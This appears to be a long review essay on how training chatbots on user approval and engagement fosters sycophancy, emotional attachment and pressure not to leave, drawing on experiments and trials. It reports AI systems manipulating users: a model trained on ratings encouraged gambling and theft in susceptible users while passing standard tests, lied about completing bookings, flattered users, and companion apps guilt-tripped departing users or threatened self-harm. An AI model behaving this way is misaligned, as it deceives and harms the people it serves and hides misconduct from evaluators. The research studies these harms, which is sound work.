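Preference training is only one source of agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tracked a model during reinforcement learning and found that some kinds of sycophancy increased, but its tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions to compare 13 versions of open models, from those that had only learned to continue text to finished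 chatbots. The earliest versions already leaned towards an answer that someone suggested in the question, and leaned further if that person was a professor. But they mostly kept their answer when a user objected without giving a reason, while every later version gave way more often. Later training includes imitating sample conversations as well as learning from preferences, so training on approval may not explain all of that change.

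### Why developers don't simply measure the later weeks

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, discuss a case much like the woman's, in which a user keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. They point out that no test that looks at only a single turn would penalise the comforting answer.

Anderson and colleagues trace the problem partly to how easy each kind of feedback is to collect. Developers can simply ask which of two replies is better, which gives a clear signal for every reply. They learn about regret or an improved relationship weeks later, if at all. By then the user has had dozens of conversations and much else has happened. If the woman is happier in June, it is hard to say which of the forty replies helped, or whether any did. Machine learning researchers call this the credit-assignment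 problem. Anderson and colleagues argue that training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful, in this case immediate satisfaction.

Evaluation has a similar gap, because standard tests look at one reply or one session and miss harm that accumulates. Commercial incentives don't correct this, since companies that charge by use or set retention targets benefit when people keep using the product, even if those people would be better off using it less. The training signal also leaves out the people a user talks about, because it reflects only the user's satisfaction. In the opening case, a reply that was unfair to the man would not be scored lower for it.

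This argument about incentives does not measure how strongly any of them affects a finished chatbot. The credit-assignment problem makes it hard to score a single reply by its later effects, but a company could randomly give two groups of users different chatbots and ask both groups how they are doing a month later. That would be enough to choose between the chatbots, though it would be a slow way to train one. Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer an optional mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing.

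### What happened when simulated users gave the ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran an early controlled experiment on training with users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, then repeated the process with new conversations. Their training method uses individual examples labelled good or bad and doesn't need pairs of replies to compare, so it suits the feedback that companies get for free.

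In a setting called therapy-talk, simulated users described a harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking, and a strong wish to continue. They rated encouragement highly, and within a few rounds of training the chatbot was providing it. When one user, a pharmacist, wanted to sell medicines from work to pay for scratch cards, the trained chatbot described this as "more like a temporary loan".

In the action-advice setting, the user was still deciding whether to do something risky, such as trying online bingo. Users who went ahead had a good time and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users went ahead much more often. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic.

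Not everyone rewards bad advice, so in further therapy-talk experiments most users rewarded good advice. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, and the profiles of the susceptible users, who rewarded bad advice, suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. In one version, half the users were susceptible, and the chatbot learned to identify them even though the only clue was that they liked red while the others liked blue.

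Most people who tried such a chatbot would see nothing wrong with it. With 2% of users susceptible, it scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Attempts to prevent the behaviour only partly worked. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training data, up to three-quarters of the total, which improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped. But in a setting where the booking tool always failed, the chatbot had learned to claim that it had made the booking. With the filter, it stopped lying and began talking users out of booking, which was a subtler problem.

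These experiments show how training on a given pattern of ratings changes a model, but not how many real people rate that way, because the researchers built the pattern into the simulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiments also couldn't observe effects on anyone's life in later weeks. Instead, another model judged harm from the transcripts. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and when the researchers tried using up to ten, training was too unstable to change the model much. The experiments therefore couldn't test the slow build-up in the woman's case.

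### What real users reward

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An automated classifier flagged those that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. The flagged interactions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user had apparently come to believe something false.

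However, approval was well below average when users had already acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. This fits the two-reply example, in which people stop approving once they face the consequences. The support is weak because the classifier often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret, and people who regret something are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. Users also chose whether to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

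Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out the worrying kinds of reply and used the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers. Choosing from more answers did not much change how common the worrying kinds were. This reward model, with its broader aims, was thus roughly neutral, whereas users' own ratings tended to favour the worrying replies.

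Meta has trained a chatbot directly on its users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) reasonably defend this approach on the grounds that paid raters following a rulebook may not want what users want. Meta AI users can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about one in a thousand replies. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, giving the heart model a small weight raised the number of hearts by 9.7%, and giving it three times that weight raised the number by 28%.

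The chatbot's tone became more bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When training gave too much weight to hearts, the chatbot began adding lines that attracted them, such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals, since people rarely send a heart after a refusal.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they considered them a sign of long-term satisfaction. Their evidence was that people who gave a larger share of hearts on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI in the second week. This correlation is with continued use and doesn't show how people's lives were going.

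### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By approving of replies that agree with them, people may therefore train a chatbot to feed their distress as well as soothe it. If the woman wrote in anger one night, she might give a thumbs-up to a reply that called the man a liar.

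OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in future.

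The two-reply example shows how a change of weights could do this. Suppose the frank reply scores 3 points higher on the main signal, and the reassuring reply scores 4 points higher in users' ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank reply leads by 1.6 points. If the two have equal weight, the reassuring reply leads by 0.5, even though the raters' and users' preferences haven't changed.

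Users' approval influenced both the update's training and OpenAI's decision to release it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company's release process included no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI relied on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. A trial that measures approval is a poor way to find faults in a model that has learned to win approval.

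OpenAI made several changes at once and published no comparison with and without the new signal, so its account does not show how much the ratings contributed. It is still useful evidence, because the people who trained the model thought users' feedback had probably made it more sycophantic.

### Approval, engagement and revenue

A company can also train a chatbot to increase use rather than approval. Chai Research did this with its app, where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes reward models trained on what users did. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply rather than press a button for a different one. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies each time,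 and the user saw the one with the highest score.

The researchers tested these reward models on separate groups of new users for thirty days. The table gives the change relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
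| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back. Session length and retention are therefore different targets, and a company that maximises session length may lose users it could have kept. The second row looks fairly benign by the test Kleinberg and his colleagues proposed, because more people returned without staying much longer each time. They may have returned because they met fewer bad replies or because they became more attached. Irvine and colleagues did not measure mood, loneliness or anything else about users' lives that could tell us which.

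Higher approval also did not always mean more engagement. Chai asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars, but using a reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only about 1%, within the margin of error. At Meta, people often used a heart to end a conversation warmly, so the chatbot that had learned to say goodbye affectionately was gaining approval by ending the session.

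These targets would favour different replies to the woman. A chatbot trained on her approval would soothe her and could then let her sleep. One trained on session length would score higher by leaving the matter slightly open and asking what the man wrote next, even if this made her feel worse. If the target were her return the following evening, the best reply might calm her that night but leave the question unresolved.

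Which behavior brings in revenue depends on how the company charges. If it sells advertising or charges by the message, it earns more when she writes more. If she pays a flat monthly fee, each message adds to the company's computing costs but brings in no extra revenue, so its ideal customer keeps the subscription and writes little. That company has no reason to want forty long evenings of conversation, but it loses money if she talks to the man, gets her answer and cancels, however highly she rated the reply that persuaded her to talk to him.

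## Do people prefer responses that are worse for their relationships?

The comparison between a reassuring reply and a frank one used invented scores. To test the idea on real people, researchers must randomly assign them different replies and measure both how much they like the reply and how it affects their relationships. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They also measured how readily chatbots take the user's side.

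### How often chatbots side with the user

Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false statement. Cheng and colleagues studied social sycophancy, which they define as excessive affirmation of the user's actions, views or self-image. A chatbot can flatter users in this way even while contradicting them. For example, if someone writes that they think they did something wrong, the chatbot might answer that they did what was right for them.

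The researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. According to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the tests ran between March and August 2025 and included GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so newer chatbots may do better or worse.

On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models said the poster was not in the wrong 51% of the time. The Decoder describes a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human reply explained that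 visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". In a third set of statements, which described harmful or dishonest acts, the models endorsed the acts 47% of the time on average.

The advice figure covers only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, which the median model gave to 885 of the 3,027 requests. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the other replies, which took no explicit side, in different ways. The Reddit figure is weaker evidence of a lean towards the user, because the way the researchers chose the posts made the human rate zero, and a model answering at random would have sided with half the posters.

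It is also debatable which humans a chatbot should resemble. Cheng and colleagues compared the chatbot with strangers who had no stake in the dispute. After Meng (2026) raised questions about the study's methods in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, they conceded that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. It is an open question whether close friends would side with the user more or less often than strangers do.

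### Liking the reply and not wanting to apologise

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum in which readers had faulted the author but GPT-4o had not. Some participants read a reply that took their side, and others read one that agreed with the forum. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and rated how much they were in the right. They also rated how willing they were to repair things by apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing something about themselves.

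In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their lives, such as excluding somebody, and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's conduct as either justified or unjustified, whatever the participant said. The table compares the group that got agreement with the group that got criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
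|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own past conflict, in live conversation | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they knew far more about the dispute than the chatbot did. In these conversations, agreement lowered willingness to repair the relationship by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The published percentages imply that even the people who got agreement stayed slightly above the midpoint, so on average they were still somewhat willing to make amends. The difference was larger on a cruder measure, which was whether people apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person. Of those who had read criticism, 75% did so, compared with 50% of those who had read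 agreement.

Yet participants preferred the agreeing replies, rating their quality 9% to 15% higher. In the live conversations, they also trusted the agreeing chatbot 8% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

Few participants seem to have recognised the flattery. They called the chatbot "objective" or "fair" about equally often whether it agreed with everything or not. This may be partly because the models rarely told users outright that they were right. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model answered that the behaviour seemed "to stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

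Neither a machine-like tone nor a label identifying the reply as AI weakened the effect on people's judgement, even though they trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it. A company therefore couldn't fix the problem by making its chatbot colder or reminding users that it is a machine. Adding the other person's point of view might help more, though the experiments did not test this separately. The agreeing replies mentioned that person and their viewpoint less often.

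### From an intention to an apology

These experiments are the most direct test so far of whether people prefer replies that are worse for their relationships. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned real people to one of two kinds of reply, then measured both how highly they rated it and how willing they were to apologise. Anthropic's records of thumbs-up ratings did not include comparisons between alternative replies, and Williams and colleagues used simulated users. The replies that made people less willing to apologise also received higher ratings, so a company that trained a model on such ratings would be training it to give that kind of reply.

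However, the experiments compared two extremes. A chatbot that insists your conduct was unacceptable is unpleasant to talk to, so it's no surprise that people rated it lower. The experiments had no neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. They therefore cannot separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism, which may have made some people more apologetic. A reply that acknowledged the user's hurt and then asked how the evening had looked to the other person might have done well on both measures. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, whereas raters in preference training choose between two.

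The idea that more repair is better is also an assumption. A crowd had at least judged the person to be at fault in the imagined disputes, but nobody had established who was at fault in the real ones, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Someone whose partner treats every evening out as a betrayal may need to hear that she has done nothing wrong.

Participants reported their intentions right after a single conversation. Nobody checked whether they apologised, whether the other person accepted, or whether they still felt in the right the next morning. Because of present bias, the criticised group's greater willingness to apologise may not have led to many more apologies. Someone who felt vindicated at night may also have calmed down and phoned the other person the next day. Nor did anyone check whether participants who intended to use the chatbot again did so, and one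 session cannot show whether the effect of agreement grows or fades with repeated use.

The woman in the opening case is not asking who was right, either, and the chatbot validates her hopes more than her conduct. The narrowing of attention applies best to her case, because her conversations also leave out the one person who could answer her.

### Bonds that the system invites

In those experiments, people described a conflict and the chatbot validated them. A companion may also encourage a bond by saying it loves or needs the user, and it may resist when the user tries to leave. Correcting one of these behaviours would leave the others in place, so a chatbot that judged every quarrel fairly could still tell the woman that it was lonely without her.

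Chen and Hiniker's *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) and *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) describe interviews with the same 16 young adults, each of whom was or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Some used companion apps and others used general chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories with the researchers.

Most participants thought the relationship had been good for them, and they often credited validation. One woman said that if you told her companion about a problem with your boyfriend, he would say you were right and the boyfriend was wrong, which made her feel that someone was on her side. Another told her companion that she gave up when things got hard. It replied that retreating was a smart way to protect herself, and afterwards she trusted it more and asked for its judgement more often. Her account matches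 the rise in trust that Cheng and colleagues measured. A third woman said she had lost some of her ability to comfort other people after so much one-sided validation, though she also said the companion had made her more patient when others lost their temper.

Companions' appeals for care felt different because the user had not asked for them. One companion repeatedly asked a woman whether she really loved him and would not accept her assurances. When a student mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that she wondered whether he would stop talking to her once his life improved. He had wanted to complain about his work and ended up asking what was worrying her.

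Some companions also presented themselves as understanding the user better than anyone else. When one woman's parents objected to her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how much it meant to her and promised to always support her. Another woman's companion reacted so jealously to her boyfriend that she began calling him her "boy best friend". While she was visiting him, it sent her phone notifications asking why she was with a person instead of it. But another companion encouraged a shy user to talk to people, and she credited its pep talks with helping her make friends at college.

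Sometimes the user starts the romance. When a woman declared her love to DeepSeek, it told her for several days that she should love someone in the real world. She kept asking and said that the refusals hurt, and eventually it agreed to be her partner. A rule against chatbots starting romances would not have prevented this one, because the chatbot gave in to her requests.

These accounts show how users experience such behaviour, but not how common it is. Chen and Hiniker recruited through online communities and contacted people who had posted about their relationships, so they probably reached unusually committed users. The participants also chose which messages to share. Chen and Hiniker attribute the behaviour to companies' commercial interest in keeping users. That is plausible, but chat excerpts alone cannot show whether the behaviour came from a company's decision, the model's training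 or the personality of a fictional character.

A larger set of transcripts suggests that signs of overreliance are much more common than visible harm. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. They define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support and regulation, and call it overreliance when it becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy. Behaviours relevant to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but only 9.8% of the users' messages. Signs of harm to the user or to a relationship appeared in 10.5% of the conversations, and no single behaviour was reliably associated with them.

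The 10.5% figure may underestimate harm because transcripts don't show harm that users never mention. Many of the histories were also short, and half of those with usable dates covered no more than a few hours. Even so, the gap between the two figures is a reason not to treat every sign of attachment as harm. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to patterns that recur and combine, rather than to a single message.

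Chen and Hiniker suggest that companions that escalate a relationship should instead match the user's level of intimacy. This would restrain the companion without forbidding affection. Matching would be harder to apply to existing bonds, because users can experience a new restriction as rejection. One participant quarrelled with her companion on Claude whenever the company tightened its safety rules, and accused the companion of breaking its promise to love her forever.

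### Pressure not to leave

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, which gives the chatbot a chance to discourage them from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye in roughly 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of chat records, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

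They then tested six popular companion apps. In 200 chats per app, a language model played the user and said it was leaving after four exchanges. Two of the researchers read the replies and looked for emotional pressure, such as complaining that the user was going too soon, claiming to be hurt or hinting at something the user would miss. Five of the six apps used it. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, or 37.4% across the five. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did, so a companion app can evidently let users leave without pressuring them to stay. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the chats were with popular characters picked at random, some of which may have been written to be dramatic.

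De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the companion replied with a neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Four other kinds of pressure, including "I exist solely for you" and a description of grabbing the user's arm, kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

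Curiosity explained part of the extra time people stayed after the "one more thing" reply. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five kinds of pressure, as people wrote back to object. Enjoyment was not the reason they stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them the user repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the user was polite about it, sometimes reassuring the chatbot before leaving.

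A further experiment with 1,160 people compared the "one more thing" reply with a neutral one. Both groups expected to enjoy continuing almost equally, at about 57 out of 100, but curiosity was about 68 with the "one more thing" reply and 51 with the neutral one. This resembles the separation of wanting from liking, although wanting to hear the end of a sentence is much weaker than craving. The reply worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so it didn't depend on a bond.

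Staying an extra minute does little harm in itself, and the participants were paid and did not know the companion. Guilt explained none of their delay in leaving, but it may matter more in a long relationship. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that people are motivated to comfort someone who seems distressed as well as to seek comfort for themselves. A companion that acts hurt appeals to both motives, because a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need. De Freitas predicts that such appeals will keep people longer the more attached they are, but experiments have not yet tested this.

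In an extreme case from Chen and Hiniker's interviews, a woman told her companion that she wanted to break up, and it answered that it would kill itself if she left. She knew that it was not a real person but was still frightened. Another user had based the character on a possessive man from a novel the woman had not read.

Banning chatbots from pressuring users to stay is easier than banning flattery or affection, because a user who says goodbye has already stated what they want. A chatbot that withholds validation has to guess what would serve the user better. A company can test for this pressure by sending its own app a few hundred farewells, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

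Companies have a commercial reason to drop the crudest versions. When 1,137 people read one of the farewells and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using the app, the average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after "I exist solely for you" and 74 after the grabbed arm. After "one more thing" it was 43, about the same as after the neutral reply. That line also kept people longest, so a company tracking engagement and cancellations would see no reason to drop it.

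## What do trials lasting weeks show about mood, attachment and wellbeing?

The experiments on flattery and farewells each lasted one sitting, but the woman in the opening case talked to her chatbot on forty evenings. Several research groups have asked people to talk to a chatbot every day for one to four weeks and tracked their mood, attachment and wellbeing. Most participants were volunteers who had not sought out a companion, so the trials are better evidence of how chatbots affect ordinary people than of how they affect their most devoted users.

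### Relief that has to be renewed

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about a fifth in both the chatbot and stranger groups. YouTube made no clear difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier. The groups were small, with roughly 40 to 60 people each. The chatbot ran on a model from the GPT-3 family, which is primitive by current standards.

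The researchers then had people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. On average, loneliness was about a sixth lower after each conversation than before it, and this drop occurred on all seven days. Loneliness also declined gradually over the week, but it declined at least as fast in a comparison group who only reported how lonely they felt. As with the woman's evenings, the conversations brought relief each time without making people less lonely at the start of the next one. In a later paper, De Freitas describes this relief as acute, not durable, and attributes it mainly to feeling heard.

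*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) describes a two-week University of British Columbia trial with 296 first-semester students. Each day, some texted Sam, a chatbot that the researchers had designed to listen, validate feelings and check in. Others texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling. But after two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely, and texting Sam had reduced loneliness no more than journaling.

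Much of the apparent conflict between these trials comes from when the researchers took their measurements. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the UBC study, told 404 Media that people feel better if you measure loneliness right after they talk to a chatbot. Her trial measured it again on day 15.

Sam expressed more empathy than the students did, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. Students were more likely to show empathy in return when their partner was a person, and Li suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they can look after someone else. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it separately. De Freitas notes that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also introduce you to other people. The researchers say that the trial does not show chatbots to be harmful,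 and that companions might help people more if they have fewer chances to meet others, such as isolated elderly adults.

### A dial for friendliness

In the four-week trial mentioned earlier, Kirk and colleagues used a technique called a steering vector to vary how friendly the chatbot was. A company can't learn how friendly to make its chatbot from trials that only compare a chatbot with a stranger or a journal.

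A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it revises layer by layer before producing the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add at one of those layers to change the model's behaviour in a chosen way. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on about 16,000 pairs of replies. Each pair had a relationship-seeking reply, containing for example jokes, claims to have feelings, talk about the AI itself or expressions of personal investment, and a more distant, relationship-avoiding reply. Training produced a list of numbers that made relationship-seeking replies more likely when added and relationship-avoiding replies more likely when subtracted.

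The dose is the number by which the vector is multiplied. At 0, the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual. At +1 it is warmest and most sociable, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, with little loss of coherence.

Written instructions could also have made a chatbot friendly, but users can persuade a chatbot to depart from its instructions. When simulated users asked models to change their manner, for example to act more like a tool, models that relied on instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

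Using the vector to make the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. In tests over a slightly wider range of doses, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. The trial therefore cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

The main study enrolled 2,028 adults who matched the UK population on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about nine in ten finished. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person's dose, whether the conversations were about emotional and personal topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session with a chatbot, followed by a month without one.

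Participants were randomly assigned to doses, topics, and chatbots with or without memory, so differences between those groups are causal evidence. Differences between one session and a month of sessions are weaker evidence, because people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other. Neither study had a group that used no AI, so the trial can show whether a warm chatbot did more or less for people than a cold one, but not whether either was better than no chatbot.

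### Less charm and more attachment

The table compares people who had relationship-seeking chatbots (+0.5 and +1) with people who had relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1). All measures run from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Average difference in points | How it changed over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot was engaging | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| The chatbot was helpful | +0.2, no clear difference | Stable |
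| They felt understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, and faster with relationship-seeking chatbots |
| They felt sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, and faster with relationship-seeking chatbots |
| They expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for answers at the start |

People gradually found the relationship-seeking chatbots less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging, at about the same rate, so the gap between them shrank. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the early judgements used in preference training overstate how much people will like a relationship-seeking chatbot later on. This is the best evidence so far that the timing of a rating matters with real users. But after twenty sessions people still found the relationship-seeking chatbots 4 points more engaging, so later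 ratings would have weakened the case for them without reversing it.

Fading excitement and growing attachment need not be a bad sign. Kirk and colleagues point out that the same thing happens in good marriages. They were worried because participants felt less understood as the weeks went by, even as they became sadder about stopping. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot, and some of it could be what people feel when any pleasant daily routine ends.

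To get a measure that did not depend on ratings, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money, but 44% chose to do it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, though this comparison was not randomised. In the randomised comparison between chatbots, goodbyes were most common with moderately friendly ones but also common with the coldest, so relationship-seeking chatbots did not clearly receive more goodbyes overall. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 4% for the other chatbots.

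After a month of conversation, most people still saw the chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, but relationship-seeking chatbots moved them 14 points towards "friend". These chatbots also raised by about 5 points people's belief that AI systems are actually conscious, which did not happen after a single session.

Other trials checked whether people kept using a chatbot once nobody was paying them to, and found much weaker signs that they wanted to return to it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the study, 62% had kept playing the games, while only 22% had kept using Replika. In the UBC trial, students who had texted another student were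 the most likely to continue, ahead of those who had texted Sam. Feeling sad that the chats are over, or expecting to want them again, evidently doesn't mean that someone will keep using a chatbot regularly. A few people may also become strongly attached while most lose interest, which an average would hide.

### Wanting the chatbot more while liking it less

To look for such people, Kirk and colleagues worked out whether each participant's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable participants found the chatbot, and wanting by how sad they felt at the end of each week. Both rose in 45% of participants and both fell in 18%. In another 14%, liking rose but wanting did not. In the remaining 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, the pattern that the theory of addiction described earlier would predict in people who are becoming dependent.

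The researchers express the effect of friendliness on this last group as a "number needed to harm", an epidemiological measure of how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected. The number was 23 for relationship-seeking chatbots compared with relationship-avoiding ones, and also 23 for emotional topics compared with political ones. It was 11 for people who had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional topics, compared with people who had neither.

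The published odds ratios imply that about 25% of people with a relationship-seeking chatbot showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of those with a relationship-avoiding one. They also imply a rate of about 27% among people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking chatbot, compared with about 18% among those who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one. Friendliness cannot explain the cases in that last group.

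"Harm" is also a strong word for what the researchers counted. They did not diagnose dependence, and they sorted people by the direction of change, so someone whose liking fell by a point and whose sadness rose by a point counts as much as someone who became distressed. If the effect carries over to real use, though, even a modest shift matters. Among ten million people who bring their emotional problems to a product, about 900,000 more would show the pattern than among ten million who use a cold chatbot for policy debates.

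### The dose that people like best

Engagingness, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at a friendliness dose of about +0.5 and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had a childhood may simply seem false.

A company that looked only at approval would therefore settle on a moderately friendly chatbot rather than the most effusive one it could build. People also became most attached at that moderate level. Users can tell when a chatbot is too friendly, but the level that attaches them most feels pleasant and natural.

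The researchers had another language model score 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by almost one point a year, and the median model of 2025 matched a dose of 0.28. At that pace, by a rough calculation from the paper's figures, the median model would have reached the peak dose during 2026. However, the data end in 2025, and companies can change course, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering update.

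The chatbot's memory had no clear effect on participants' wellbeing or on how much they liked it, although they could easily tell whether it remembered them. Memory did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, found something similar when 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated conversations than on whether it had personal information about them. Both trials gave the chatbot days or weeks of history at most, so they do not show what a year of shared memories would do.

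### Better moods without better months

Kirk and colleagues measured people's mood before and after each emotional conversation. Relationship-seeking chatbots left people about 2.5 points more positive than relationship-avoiding ones, but this benefit faded over the month.

It also did not lead to better health. At the start and end of the trial, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social contact, which the researchers combined into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The difference in emotional health between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread, and a difference of 0.2 is conventionally called small. The trial therefore ruled out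 even a small average effect in either direction. The difference in social health was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10.

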